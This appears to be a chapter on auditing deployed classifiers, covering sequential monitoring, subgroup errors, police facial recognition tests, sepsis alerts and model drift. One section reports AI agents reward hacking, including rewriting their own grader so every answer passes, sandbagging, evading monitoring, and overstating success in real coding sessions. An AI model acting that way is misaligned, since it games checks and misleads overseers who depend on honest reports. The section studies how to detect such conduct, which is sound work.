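These delays are for the original bet, with multipliers of 1.95 and 0.95. Each tenfold reduction in the rate of false alarms adds only about 110 labels to the delay. With 100 labels a week, a limit of 5,000 allows at most about one false alarm a year on average, and the auditor would notice a doubling of the error rate in roughly four weeks. If the labels take three months to arrive, noticing it would take roughly four months, and changing the limit can't shorten the wait for labels.

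Large changes are much easier to catch. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) also aimed for an average of 5,000 steps before a false alarm, in a test of tracking an object and detecting a sudden manoeuvre. Its method took about 20.5 steps on average to detect the manoeuvre and raised no false alarms. Competing methods that used rules of thumb for when to stop systematically exceeded their error limits.

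### Adding machine-made labels

When expert labels are scarce, a second model can label many more cases, but its mistakes would bias the estimated error rate. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a few human labels to measure this bias and subtract it.

Suppose a machine labels 1,500 claims, and by its labels the classifier is wrong on 12% of them. Experts and the machine both label another 100 claims. On these, the classifier is wrong on 11% by the machine's labels but 8% by the experts'. The machine's labels overstate the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

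This estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the machine's labels are, provided that both groups are random samples from the same period. Inaccurate machine labels only make it less precise. If the two sets of labels disagree about the classifier's correctness on five of the 100 claims, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the experts' labels alone.

The auditor can get a more precise estimate by relying only partly on the machine. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 8% + 0.6 × (12% − 11%) = 8.6%, and the standard error falls to about 1.9 points. Without the machine, the experts would have had to label almost twice as many claims to reach this precision. Zhang and colleagues choose the weight from earlier data so that the false-alarm guarantee still holds, then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the corrected estimates.

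They compared their method with the version that uses only human labels. At each step, both received one human-labelled case, and theirs also received 15 machine-labelled ones. The first two rows of the table come from an experiment in which they gradually added noise to images, and the third from one in which they gave a language model questions it could not answer.

| Task and labelling model | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with machine labels added |
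|---|---|---|---|
| Images, larger network | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| Images, the monitored model itself | – | Step 790 | Step 760 |
| Questions, language model | Step 280 | Step 530 | Step 500 |

The delay fell from 200 steps to 160 in the first case and from 250 to 220 in the third. The savings were modest, since it took thousands of machine labels to save 30 or 40 human ones. Better labelling models shortened the delay more. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. A monitor that used no human labels failed to raise an alarm during the image experiment. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments. A provider who insisted on 5% would have to wait longer with either method.

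Fresh human labels at every step also protect against changes in the labelling model. Without them, a provider may mistake an update to the labelling model for a change in the monitored system. Li addresses this by having the model regrade, at regular intervals, a fixed set of cases that people labelled before monitoring began. Since the cases never change, any systematic shift in their grades must come from the labelling model. When Li replaced one version of a commercial model with the next, a betting test on the fixed cases detected the change in all 60 runs, and the change was never attributed to the monitored system.

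### AI auditors and their false alarms

Some auditors now have AI do most of the reading. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to examine when it investigated a hack carried out by AI agents (programs that work through long tasks on their own). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that their analysis agents may have made errors they had not caught.

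Hall and Thompson tested how well AI auditors classify transcripts by whether they contain misconduct, using transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. The auditors looked for reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. In one transcript, an agent rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and every AI auditor caught it.

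At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging was mostly artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed the instruction from its written reasoning. Hall and Thompson found that they had to sift through more false alarms as they tried harder to catch every real case.

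The base-rate problem applies here too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe overstatement of success in a similar share. If 2% of 8,600 sessions contain misconduct, an auditor that flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest would flag about 138 of the 172 bad sessions and 421 of the 8,428 good ones. About three in four alarms would be false. The two studies covered different kinds of misconduct, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

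A sequential test can keep the false positive rate at a chosen level while an agent is still working. *E-valuator* (2025) builds one from the scores that a checking model gives to each step. In its experiments, the share of successful runs it wrongly flagged stayed within the chosen level on every dataset. Calibrating the scores did not provide that guarantee. A stricter level also lets more unsuccessful runs through.

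Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Even the estimate depends on knowing the auditor's error rates accurately. If the false positive rate in the example were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the label-shift formula from the previous section would give a misconduct rate of 3.3% of sessions instead of the true 2%.

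## Errors concentrated in particular groups or settings

The tests in the previous section track a single error rate for all cases, and that rate can stay within its limit even when the classifier often fails for a small group. Suppose a benefits classifier misclassifies 1% of 95,000 ordinary claims and 20% of 5,000 claims that come with foreign payslips. That is 950 + 1,000 = 1,950 errors in 100,000 claims, or just under 2%. An auditor with a limit of 5% would raise no alarm, although more than half the errors occur in the 5% of claims with foreign payslips. If the error rate for those claims doubled to 40%, the overall rate would still be below 3%.

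*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) uses the term hidden stratification for a drop in performance that appears only in subsets of the cases. It also distinguishes single errors from failure modes, which are tendencies to repeat the same error under certain conditions. These conditions may involve a particular group of people, hospital, type of camera or threshold setting.

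### Looking for failure modes

In error analysis, reviewers collect a sample of the classifier's wrong decisions and look for what they have in common. This can reveal a group that nobody had thought to check. Reviewers also need correct decisions for comparison. If 60 of 100 errors concern self-employed claimants, that is a strong warning when the self-employed make 10% of claims, but not a warning when they make 60%.

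Subgroup testing compares error rates across groups that the auditor names in advance. It covers only recorded characteristics. For example, a department that does not record where payslips come from cannot calculate the error rate for foreign payslips.

In a stress test, which Liu and colleagues call adversarial testing, the auditor deliberately changes the inputs and checks whether the output changes when it should not. For example, a skin cancer classifier may learn to rely on the marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. An auditor could test for this by adding such marks to photographs of harmless moles. Liu and colleagues would count even a correct diagnosis based on the marks as an error, because the classifier is likely to fail when the marks are missing. Stress tests can expose failures in conditions too rare to appear in a sample, but they do not show how often those conditions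 arise.

A classifier that matches human accuracy can still fail in new ways. Liu and colleagues report that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, as when a radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for a second. Software does not tire, but it makes other mistakes. A hospital that replaced a radiologist with an equally accurate classifier could therefore have the same error rate but harm different patients.

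### False findings among many groups

Testing many groups produces false findings, just as testing every week does. If a classifier treats 100 groups equally well and the auditor tests each group at the 5% level, about five will appear to have a problem. Combining two sexes, three ethnic groups, four age bands and five offices already gives 120 groups.

As before, dividing the 5% among the tests makes real problems harder to find. With 200 labelled cases in each group and a normal error rate of 5%, the auditor would need 22 errors instead of 16 to flag a group. If the classifier errs on 10% of cases in one group, the chance of flagging that group falls from 86% to 35%.

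Drawing a second sample is often a better compromise. The auditor flags groups at 16 errors as before, then draws 200 new cases from each flagged group and repeats the test. About one in twenty false findings remains after the second test, an average of 0.25 for 100 sound groups, while the faulty group has a 73% chance of failing both tests. The second round needs roughly 1,200 cases on top of the original 20,000. These must be new cases because retesting the old ones would reproduce any chance excess of errors.

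### Face searches on the Police National Database

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database for a match to an unknown face, such as one from a doorbell camera. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are and, if the police set a threshold, returns only photographs that score above it.

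The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute, to test the software. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, appeared in December 2025. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, most of them actors and extras and the rest teenage police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

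In 3,513 searches, the person's own photograph was in the database. The hit rate is the share of these searches that returned it. In another 3,914 searches, the person's photograph was not in the database, so any photograph the software returned was of the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one photograph above the threshold. The table shows both rates.

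| Threshold | Hit rate, all | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

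At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall, but 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The high rate for Black women explains much of the overall gap between women (3.8%) and men (1.5%). The rate for white women was only 0.1%, and among Asian subjects the rate was higher for men than for women.

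The laboratory made twelve main comparisons between groups, six of hit rates and six of false positives, and judged that it did not need to correct for their number. A simple correction would divide the 5% significance threshold by twelve, lowering it to about 0.4%. The differences in false positives between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, would still be significant, since chance alone would produce each less than 0.1% of the time. The overall difference between the sexes (2.5% of the time) would not be, and the difference between age groups (0.5%) would fall just short.

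### What the threshold changes

The results at 0.90 alone show no false positives in any group, but the hit rates are 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects. Raising the threshold therefore removes the disparity in false positives but exposes one in hit rates. Police may consider that worthwhile, since a missed match doesn't advance a case, while a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

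Comparisons between groups also depend on the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. That is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but the ratio falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, while the gap widens from 10 to 35 to 57 percentage points. The ratio of 100 is also imprecise, because the standard error for white women is as large as their false positive rate, which suggests that all their false positives came from one person.

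The National Physical Laboratory points out that the risk from a false match falls on people in the database, who may become suspects, rather than on the person in the search image. It adds that most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the image, so the number from each group also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares changed to 9% and 29%. It concluded that the mix of search images can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The imbalance is still large, however, because Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests it used and white men for 69%.

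These rates would not carry over unchanged to the live system. Its database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, which makes false matches more likely, and it has a different mix of people. The search images in the test were also sharp and showed the whole face, unlike much security footage.

### What the police and the regulator knew

The Home Office acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to return the wrong people from some groups. It said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. Neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council would tell Wilding and Boffey what that setting was. In the laboratory's test, however, hit rates that high occurred only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false positives differed greatly between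 groups.

Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. After the chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer with a lead. The council reversed its decision a month later because forces complained of too few leads.

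Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7 correct matches in every 100. If the police made a similar change, either most of the lost leads were false or real search images score far lower than the test images did. An auditor could find out which by checking a random sample of the lost leads against investigation outcomes.

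The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The deputy commissioner also asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

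The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database ran version 5.5 of the existing algorithm when 5.9 was current, and that the vendor says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. In the meantime, the Home Office relied on a trained operator and then an investigator to check every possible match, and they had to find other evidence before acting.

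The laboratory had tested only the algorithm, so its results could not show how well these checks worked. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectors published their findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately. Users also uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced an independent watchdog for the technology.

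### One false alert in 383,000

Essex Police used live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to a possible match. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, in 2025 the force reported one false alert from more than 383,000 match attempts.

If each attempt was one passer-by, and officers recognised every false alert as false, this is good evidence of a low overall rate. The equivalent of the 3/n rule for a single event is about 4.7/n, so the true rate was probably no higher than 1 in 81,000.

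The overall false alert rate is much weaker evidence about any one group. Suppose 2% of the faces, or about 7,700, belonged to Black women, and none of them set off the alert. By the 3/n rule, their false alert rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,600, about 150 times the overall rate. London's Metropolitan Police reported a similarly low rate, 10 false alerts from 3.1 million faces, but eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If half of the faces scanned had belonged to ethnic minorities, there would be about a 5% chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts falling on them.

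The Essex figure also gives no indication of how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised.

Essex Police said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from a test of another company's algorithm. Each algorithm has its own scale of similarity scores, so a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

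Essex Police's list of deployments ends on 26 August 2025. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the force identified possible accuracy and bias risks and paused the system before the regulator's audit in November 2025. The audit, published in March 2026, rated the force "reasonable" for data protection, which is a different criterion from accuracy.

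### Two later tests of the Essex system

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the algorithm on video of the same 401 people, who had each walked past police cameras about ten times in London or Cardiff. The false alert rates in the table are for a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, deliberately much larger than any that police use.

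| Threshold | Hit rate | False alerts | People who caused them | Rate, Black | Rate, Asian | Rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Essex used a threshold of 55. The laboratory expects the false alert rate to shrink in proportion to the watchlist, from about 1 in 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000 to 1 in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. At the lower rate, 383,000 passers-by would set off six or seven false alerts, but Essex reported one. The mix of people may explain part of the difference. White subjects caused no false alerts at thresholds of 50 or above, and Essex has a large white majority, while the test group was 42% white.

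The laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at a setting of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people caused false alerts at that setting: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman set off five of the seven alerts, on half of her ten walks. If everybody in the test had been equally likely to cause false alerts, the chance that none of the three would be white was about one in five. The result therefore fits equal treatment and the pattern at 50 and below, where the differences were significant, equally well. The test needed more people. More walks by the same people would not have helped much, because a face that resembles someone on the watchlist will keep setting off alerts.

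At a threshold of 50, whether the laboratory judged the system equitable depended on the size of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests fewer than 1 false alert per 1,000 passers-by. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 370, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. It judged the same system equitable with 1,800 photographs, which lowered the rate to about 1 in 3,700. Science & Technology in Policing's official summary, *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds examined but gives the findings on group differences only for 55 and 63.

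Hit rates also varied by place and day, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. This range was slightly wider than the range between groups, and the two effects are hard to separate because more Black subjects attended on the Piccadilly day. Black men had the highest hit rate of any group, 94%, and some of that may be due to where and when they walked. An auditor can reduce this confusion by comparing groups within each site.

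Researchers at the University of Cambridge ran a separate experiment with Essex Police, using paid actors. Biometric Update reports that the system found only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold of 55, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test, although false alerts were again extremely rare. It was more likely to recognise men than women, and Black participants than other participants. The laboratory's conditions were favourable, because it photographed its subjects for the watchlist on the same day that they walked past the cameras, in bright weather, and asked them not to look down at their phones. Police watchlists contain older pictures, and the people on them have not been asked to avoid looking at their phones. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to how the system would perform on Essex streets, but it applies only to the way the force used the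 system at the time.

### Sepsis alerts and the vendor's figures

Hospitals that buy a classifier face a similar question about whether accuracy figures from elsewhere apply to them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) independently checked a commercial model that flags possible sepsis in children, and found that it performed worse than the vendor had reported. When the model's score exceeded a threshold, an alert interrupted the emergency nurse, and staff met to discuss the child. The study covered 331,061 visits to two emergency departments after the system was introduced, of which 1,114 (about 1 in 300) involved sepsis.

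The researchers accounted for the threshold in use and the timing of alerts when they counted predictions. An alert that arrives after treatment has begun is of little use. In a hypothetical example, the score exceeds the threshold for 80 of 100 children with sepsis, but for 35 of those 80 it does so only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The detection rate is 80% if every alert counts and 45% if only timely ones do.

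Care seemed to improve despite the weaker predictions, but the evidence is thin. Children with sepsis received their first fluids almost 17 minutes sooner than before the system's introduction, and the average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%), which could be chance. The researchers compared five outcomes, and the strongest result, for fluids, had a p-value of 0.03, which would not meet the threshold of 0.01 after correcting for five comparisons. Comparing two periods also cannot separate the model's effect from other changes in the departments.

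*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) isolated the effect of the scoring method by scoring the same hourly predictions in three ways. The predictions came from a model trained on American intensive-care data and applied to 40,132 admissions in Berlin, 10.3% of them with sepsis.

Fixed-horizon scoring takes one prediction per patient, for example six hours before sepsis begins. Peak scoring takes each patient's highest prediction before onset. Continuous scoring uses every hourly prediction and counts a high score as correct only if sepsis begins within the next six hours. For patients who never develop sepsis, the researchers had to choose an end point, either the end of the record or a time matched to a patient with sepsis.

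Peak scoring is sensitive to that choice because a longer stay gives a patient more chances of a high score. If a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold in any hour, independently of other hours, the chance of exceeding it at least once is 21% over one day and 82% over seven. Patients without sepsis therefore look riskier when their records run until discharge. Matching the end points raised the model's apparent accuracy under peak scoring but changed it little under the other two methods.

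The area under the curve was 0.84 on the American test data. In Berlin, it was 0.67 with continuous scoring, about the same with peak scoring, and 0.61 with a fixed horizon. Part of that fall may come from the labels, because the Berlin records contained no microbiology results and the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. All three methods gave better results when the model predicted less far ahead. The researchers prefer continuous scoring because it is closest to how a hospital monitors patients. A hospital that compared the fixed-horizon 0.61 with the American 0.84 would see a fall of 0.23, of which 0.06 came from the change of scoring method.

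## Audits of models that keep changing

A hospital's accuracy figures from this year and last year may not be comparable, just as its own figure may not be comparable with a vendor's. Conditions may have changed, for example because new kinds of patient arrive, the provider may have changed the model, or the measuring procedure may have changed, for example because reviewers now follow a different guide. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining a model won't correct for a change in how reviewers decide what counts as an error.

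Providers often change their models, sometimes without disclosing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) cites work from 2022 that found significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning services it tested.

### One version under one configuration

An audit result describes the version the auditor tested. If the classifier is a file, the auditor can identify it by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. But the same file can produce different decisions if the provider changes the threshold, the way inputs are prepared, or the arithmetic used to run the model.

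In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same models on the same records with the same thresholds to measure the effect of differences in arithmetic. Ordinary differences had little effect. A faster, less exact way of multiplying numbers changed 41 of one model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. In the main tests, such differences never changed whether a model passed the audit.

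Changes that reduce the computing a model needs had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger language model with 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, it classified 54% of people as employed instead of 45%. The gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the model now passed a test with a 5-point limit. It still failed when they adjusted the threshold to select the original number of people, so the 8-bit version was not clearly fairer. At the original thresholds, results changed between pass and fail only when the limit was inside the confidence interval. An auditor can therefore worry less about small technical changes when a result is far from the limit.

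An outsider who uses a model on the provider's servers has no file to hash. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call an audit claim "bound" if someone can later establish which configuration it describes. They tested whether a code that OpenAI attached to its responses could identify the configuration. Over two months they collected 69,600 responses to one fixed prompt from six model names. A version of GPT-4.1 with a fixed date in its name returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4% of responses. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers, so a new code does not prove that the model's decisions changed. But an auditor cannot use the code to prove that the configuration is still the same.

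Ristea and Mavroudis suggest having secure hardware sign each response together with a record of the configuration. This would tie the response to the recorded configuration, but it requires the provider's cooperation and equipment that few providers have in place.

### Updates that preserve the audited property

Repeating the whole audit after every update would be expensive. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates an auditor could approve in advance. They focus on statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people the classifier flags. If it flags 10% of men and 8% of women, the gap is 2 points. Approval covers only the property the auditor checked. An update that flags 15% of men and 13% of women keeps the gap at 2 points, even if it flags entirely different people and makes twice as many mistakes.

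In Ajarra and Basu's theory, the provider gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know how that model works, but must know which models the provider may switch to, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. In a weak audit, the auditor estimates the current gap and finds one permitted model with nearly the same gap. In a strong audit, the auditor finds every such model. Ajarra and Basu call this set the prospect class, and the provider can switch to any model in it without changing the gap by more than the tolerance. An earlier theory required the updated model to repeat the old one's decisions on the auditor's test cases, which ruled out almost any real update.

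The difficulty of the audit depends on how varied the permitted models are. The usual measure of this variety, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. It is three for classifiers that draw a straight line through two features, because a line can separate any subset of three suitably placed people from the rest, giving eight possible sets of flags. If two of the people are men and one is a woman, those eight sets produce only five different gaps between the percentages of men and women flagged: zero, 50 points either way, or 100 points either way. Ajarra and Basu's SP dimension counts only the differences that matter for statistical parity, so here it is log₂(5), or about 2.3, instead of 3.

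The number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, and halving the tolerance roughly quadruples it. The bound on this number rises slowly as more models are permitted. For a weak audit at 95% confidence, going from a thousand permitted models to a million raises the bound by less than 60%. But Ajarra and Basu prove that no finite sample is enough if the VC dimension is unlimited, so if a provider reserves the right to make any change at all, an auditor cannot approve the changes in advance.

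They tested the method on records of reoffending and student performance, using a simple model that the provider might replace with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the reoffending data and 0.8 on the student data. The theory also assumes that the population stays the same. If new kinds of claimant arrive, the gap can change even if the model isn't updated.

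Regulators have begun to accept a looser form of advance approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes. Changes that follow the plan, such as retraining on more data, need no new approval, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to justify their reference standards and keep test data separate from development, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

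An update can change decisions it was not meant to affect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) had developers declare before training which inputs an update should affect, then counted the decisions that changed on other inputs. They tested mainly language models answering multiple-choice questions. For updates meant to add specialist knowledge or a new policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a test of overall accuracy would have shown nothing wrong. Counting changed decisions requires no labels, because it only compares the model's outputs before and after the update.

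### Comparing the update with its frozen predecessor

To find out whether an update increased or reduced errors, the auditor can keep a frozen copy of the old version and run both versions on the same new cases, so that any change in the world affects both. For example, reviewers could label 4,000 random benefit claims, and the auditor could count each version's errors on them.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
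|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 3,600 | 72 | 3,672 |
| Old version wrong | 120 | 208 | 328 |
| Total | 3,720 | 280 | 4,000 |

The old version misclassifies 8.2% of claims and the new one 7.0%, a fall of 1.2 percentage points. The 3,808 claims on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so the difference comes entirely from the other 192. The standard error of the difference is about 0.35 points, which gives a 95% interval from −1.9 to −0.5 points. If the auditor had tested each version on its own random sample of 4,000 claims, the standard error would have been 0.59 points. Matching the precision of the paired comparison would require about three times as many claims.

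The auditor could also have avoided most of the labelling. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that an auditor can compare the two versions' outputs and label only the cases where they disagree. For a yes/no classifier, 192 labels would have given the same difference in error rates, though not either version's own error rate. If the versions disagree on only 0.3% of claims, their error rates cannot differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, so the auditor needs no labels. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. When labels were necessary, a typical audit took 327 instead of 2,906.

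Small losses can still add up over many updates. If the auditor tolerates an increase of 0.5 percentage points each time, ten approved updates could raise the error rate by almost 5 points. The auditor could detect this by comparing each update with the version that passed the original audit, as well as with the version it replaces.

### More verdicts and more wrong ones

Paired comparisons become harder when auditors want to know whether an update narrowed the gap between two groups. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026), simulated auditors compared updated models with their frozen predecessors over ten reporting periods. For each period, they subtracted the size of the old model's gap from the size of the new model's gap, then averaged the differences.

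Sampling error makes small gaps look larger than they are. If two groups have the same error rate, their rates in a sample will usually differ a little. Because the size of a gap cannot be negative, these differences do not average out to zero. In one example, the old model had no gap and the new one had a gap of 5 points. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the old model's gap appeared to be 2 points on average, so the estimated increase was about 3 points instead of 5. More periods of the same size would narrow the confidence interval, but it would still be centered on the wrong figure.

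Ceross and Zhu then compared ways of calculating the interval. Several of these, including the three in the table below, use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the audited cases and recalculates the result each time. A percentile interval contains the middle 95% of those results. A basic interval is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate, so it has the same width. For example, if the estimated change is −2 points and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +0.5, the basic interval runs from −4.5 to −1. If only a change of more than 0.5 points counts, the percentile interval is inconclusive, while the basic one indicates that the gap has narrowed.

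The next table covers 2,000 simulated audits of true positive rates, with 1,250 cases per period and a margin of 0.5 points. Coverage, which should be 95%, is the share of intervals that contained the true change. The third method draws smaller bootstrap samples.

| Interval | Coverage | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
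| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller samples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Changing from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct verdicts, but more than fourteen times as many wrong ones. Both methods used the same cases and the same bootstrap draws, so the auditors had no more evidence than before. Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were that the gap had narrowed when it had not. Such a verdict could lead a provider to stop looking for a problem that is getting worse. In one audit, the third method produced this verdict although the true gap had widened by 2.1 points.

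An audit can reach the right verdict even when its intervals have low coverage. In the example with a true increase of 5 points, only 12% of percentile intervals contained the true figure. Yet 58% of the audits correctly found an increase and none reached a wrong verdict, because the intervals were too low but still above the margin. Basic intervals had higher coverage in some other settings, so the simulations do not show that percentile intervals are always better. An auditor has to choose the method and the margin before seeing the results, and test the method on simulated data that resemble the real case.

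Ceross and Zhu also want audits to report each group's error rates, because a gap can narrow when one group's results get worse. They show this with US census data on employment. Updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted the records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.5 points.

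### A fairness audit repeated after a year

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit result holds that long for a language model run on a provider's servers. The models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and an elite or ordinary education. Each run had 216 combinations, each repeated 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

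Only one of the four models from 2025 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. This was the dated version of GPT-4.1 that Ristea and Mavroudis also examined. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Its preference for French over white American names disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together, but no single change was significant after correcting for multiple tests and allowing for there being only 36 founder names. The prompts were identical to the last character, so they cannot explain the change. A repeat five weeks later detected no difference from the second audit, which makes chance variation between runs a less likely explanation.

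The replacement models also preferred elite founders, but in different ways. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite group's advantage in funding amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. For DeepSeek and two other providers, the dates in the comparison also differ by a year, so the new model may not account for all of the change.

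Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it serves a model, from product drift, in which the model's name comes to refer to a different model. Google's change log has an example of product drift: from 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral had each said they would give six months' notice before retiring such models, but each gave three months' notice for its model in the audit.

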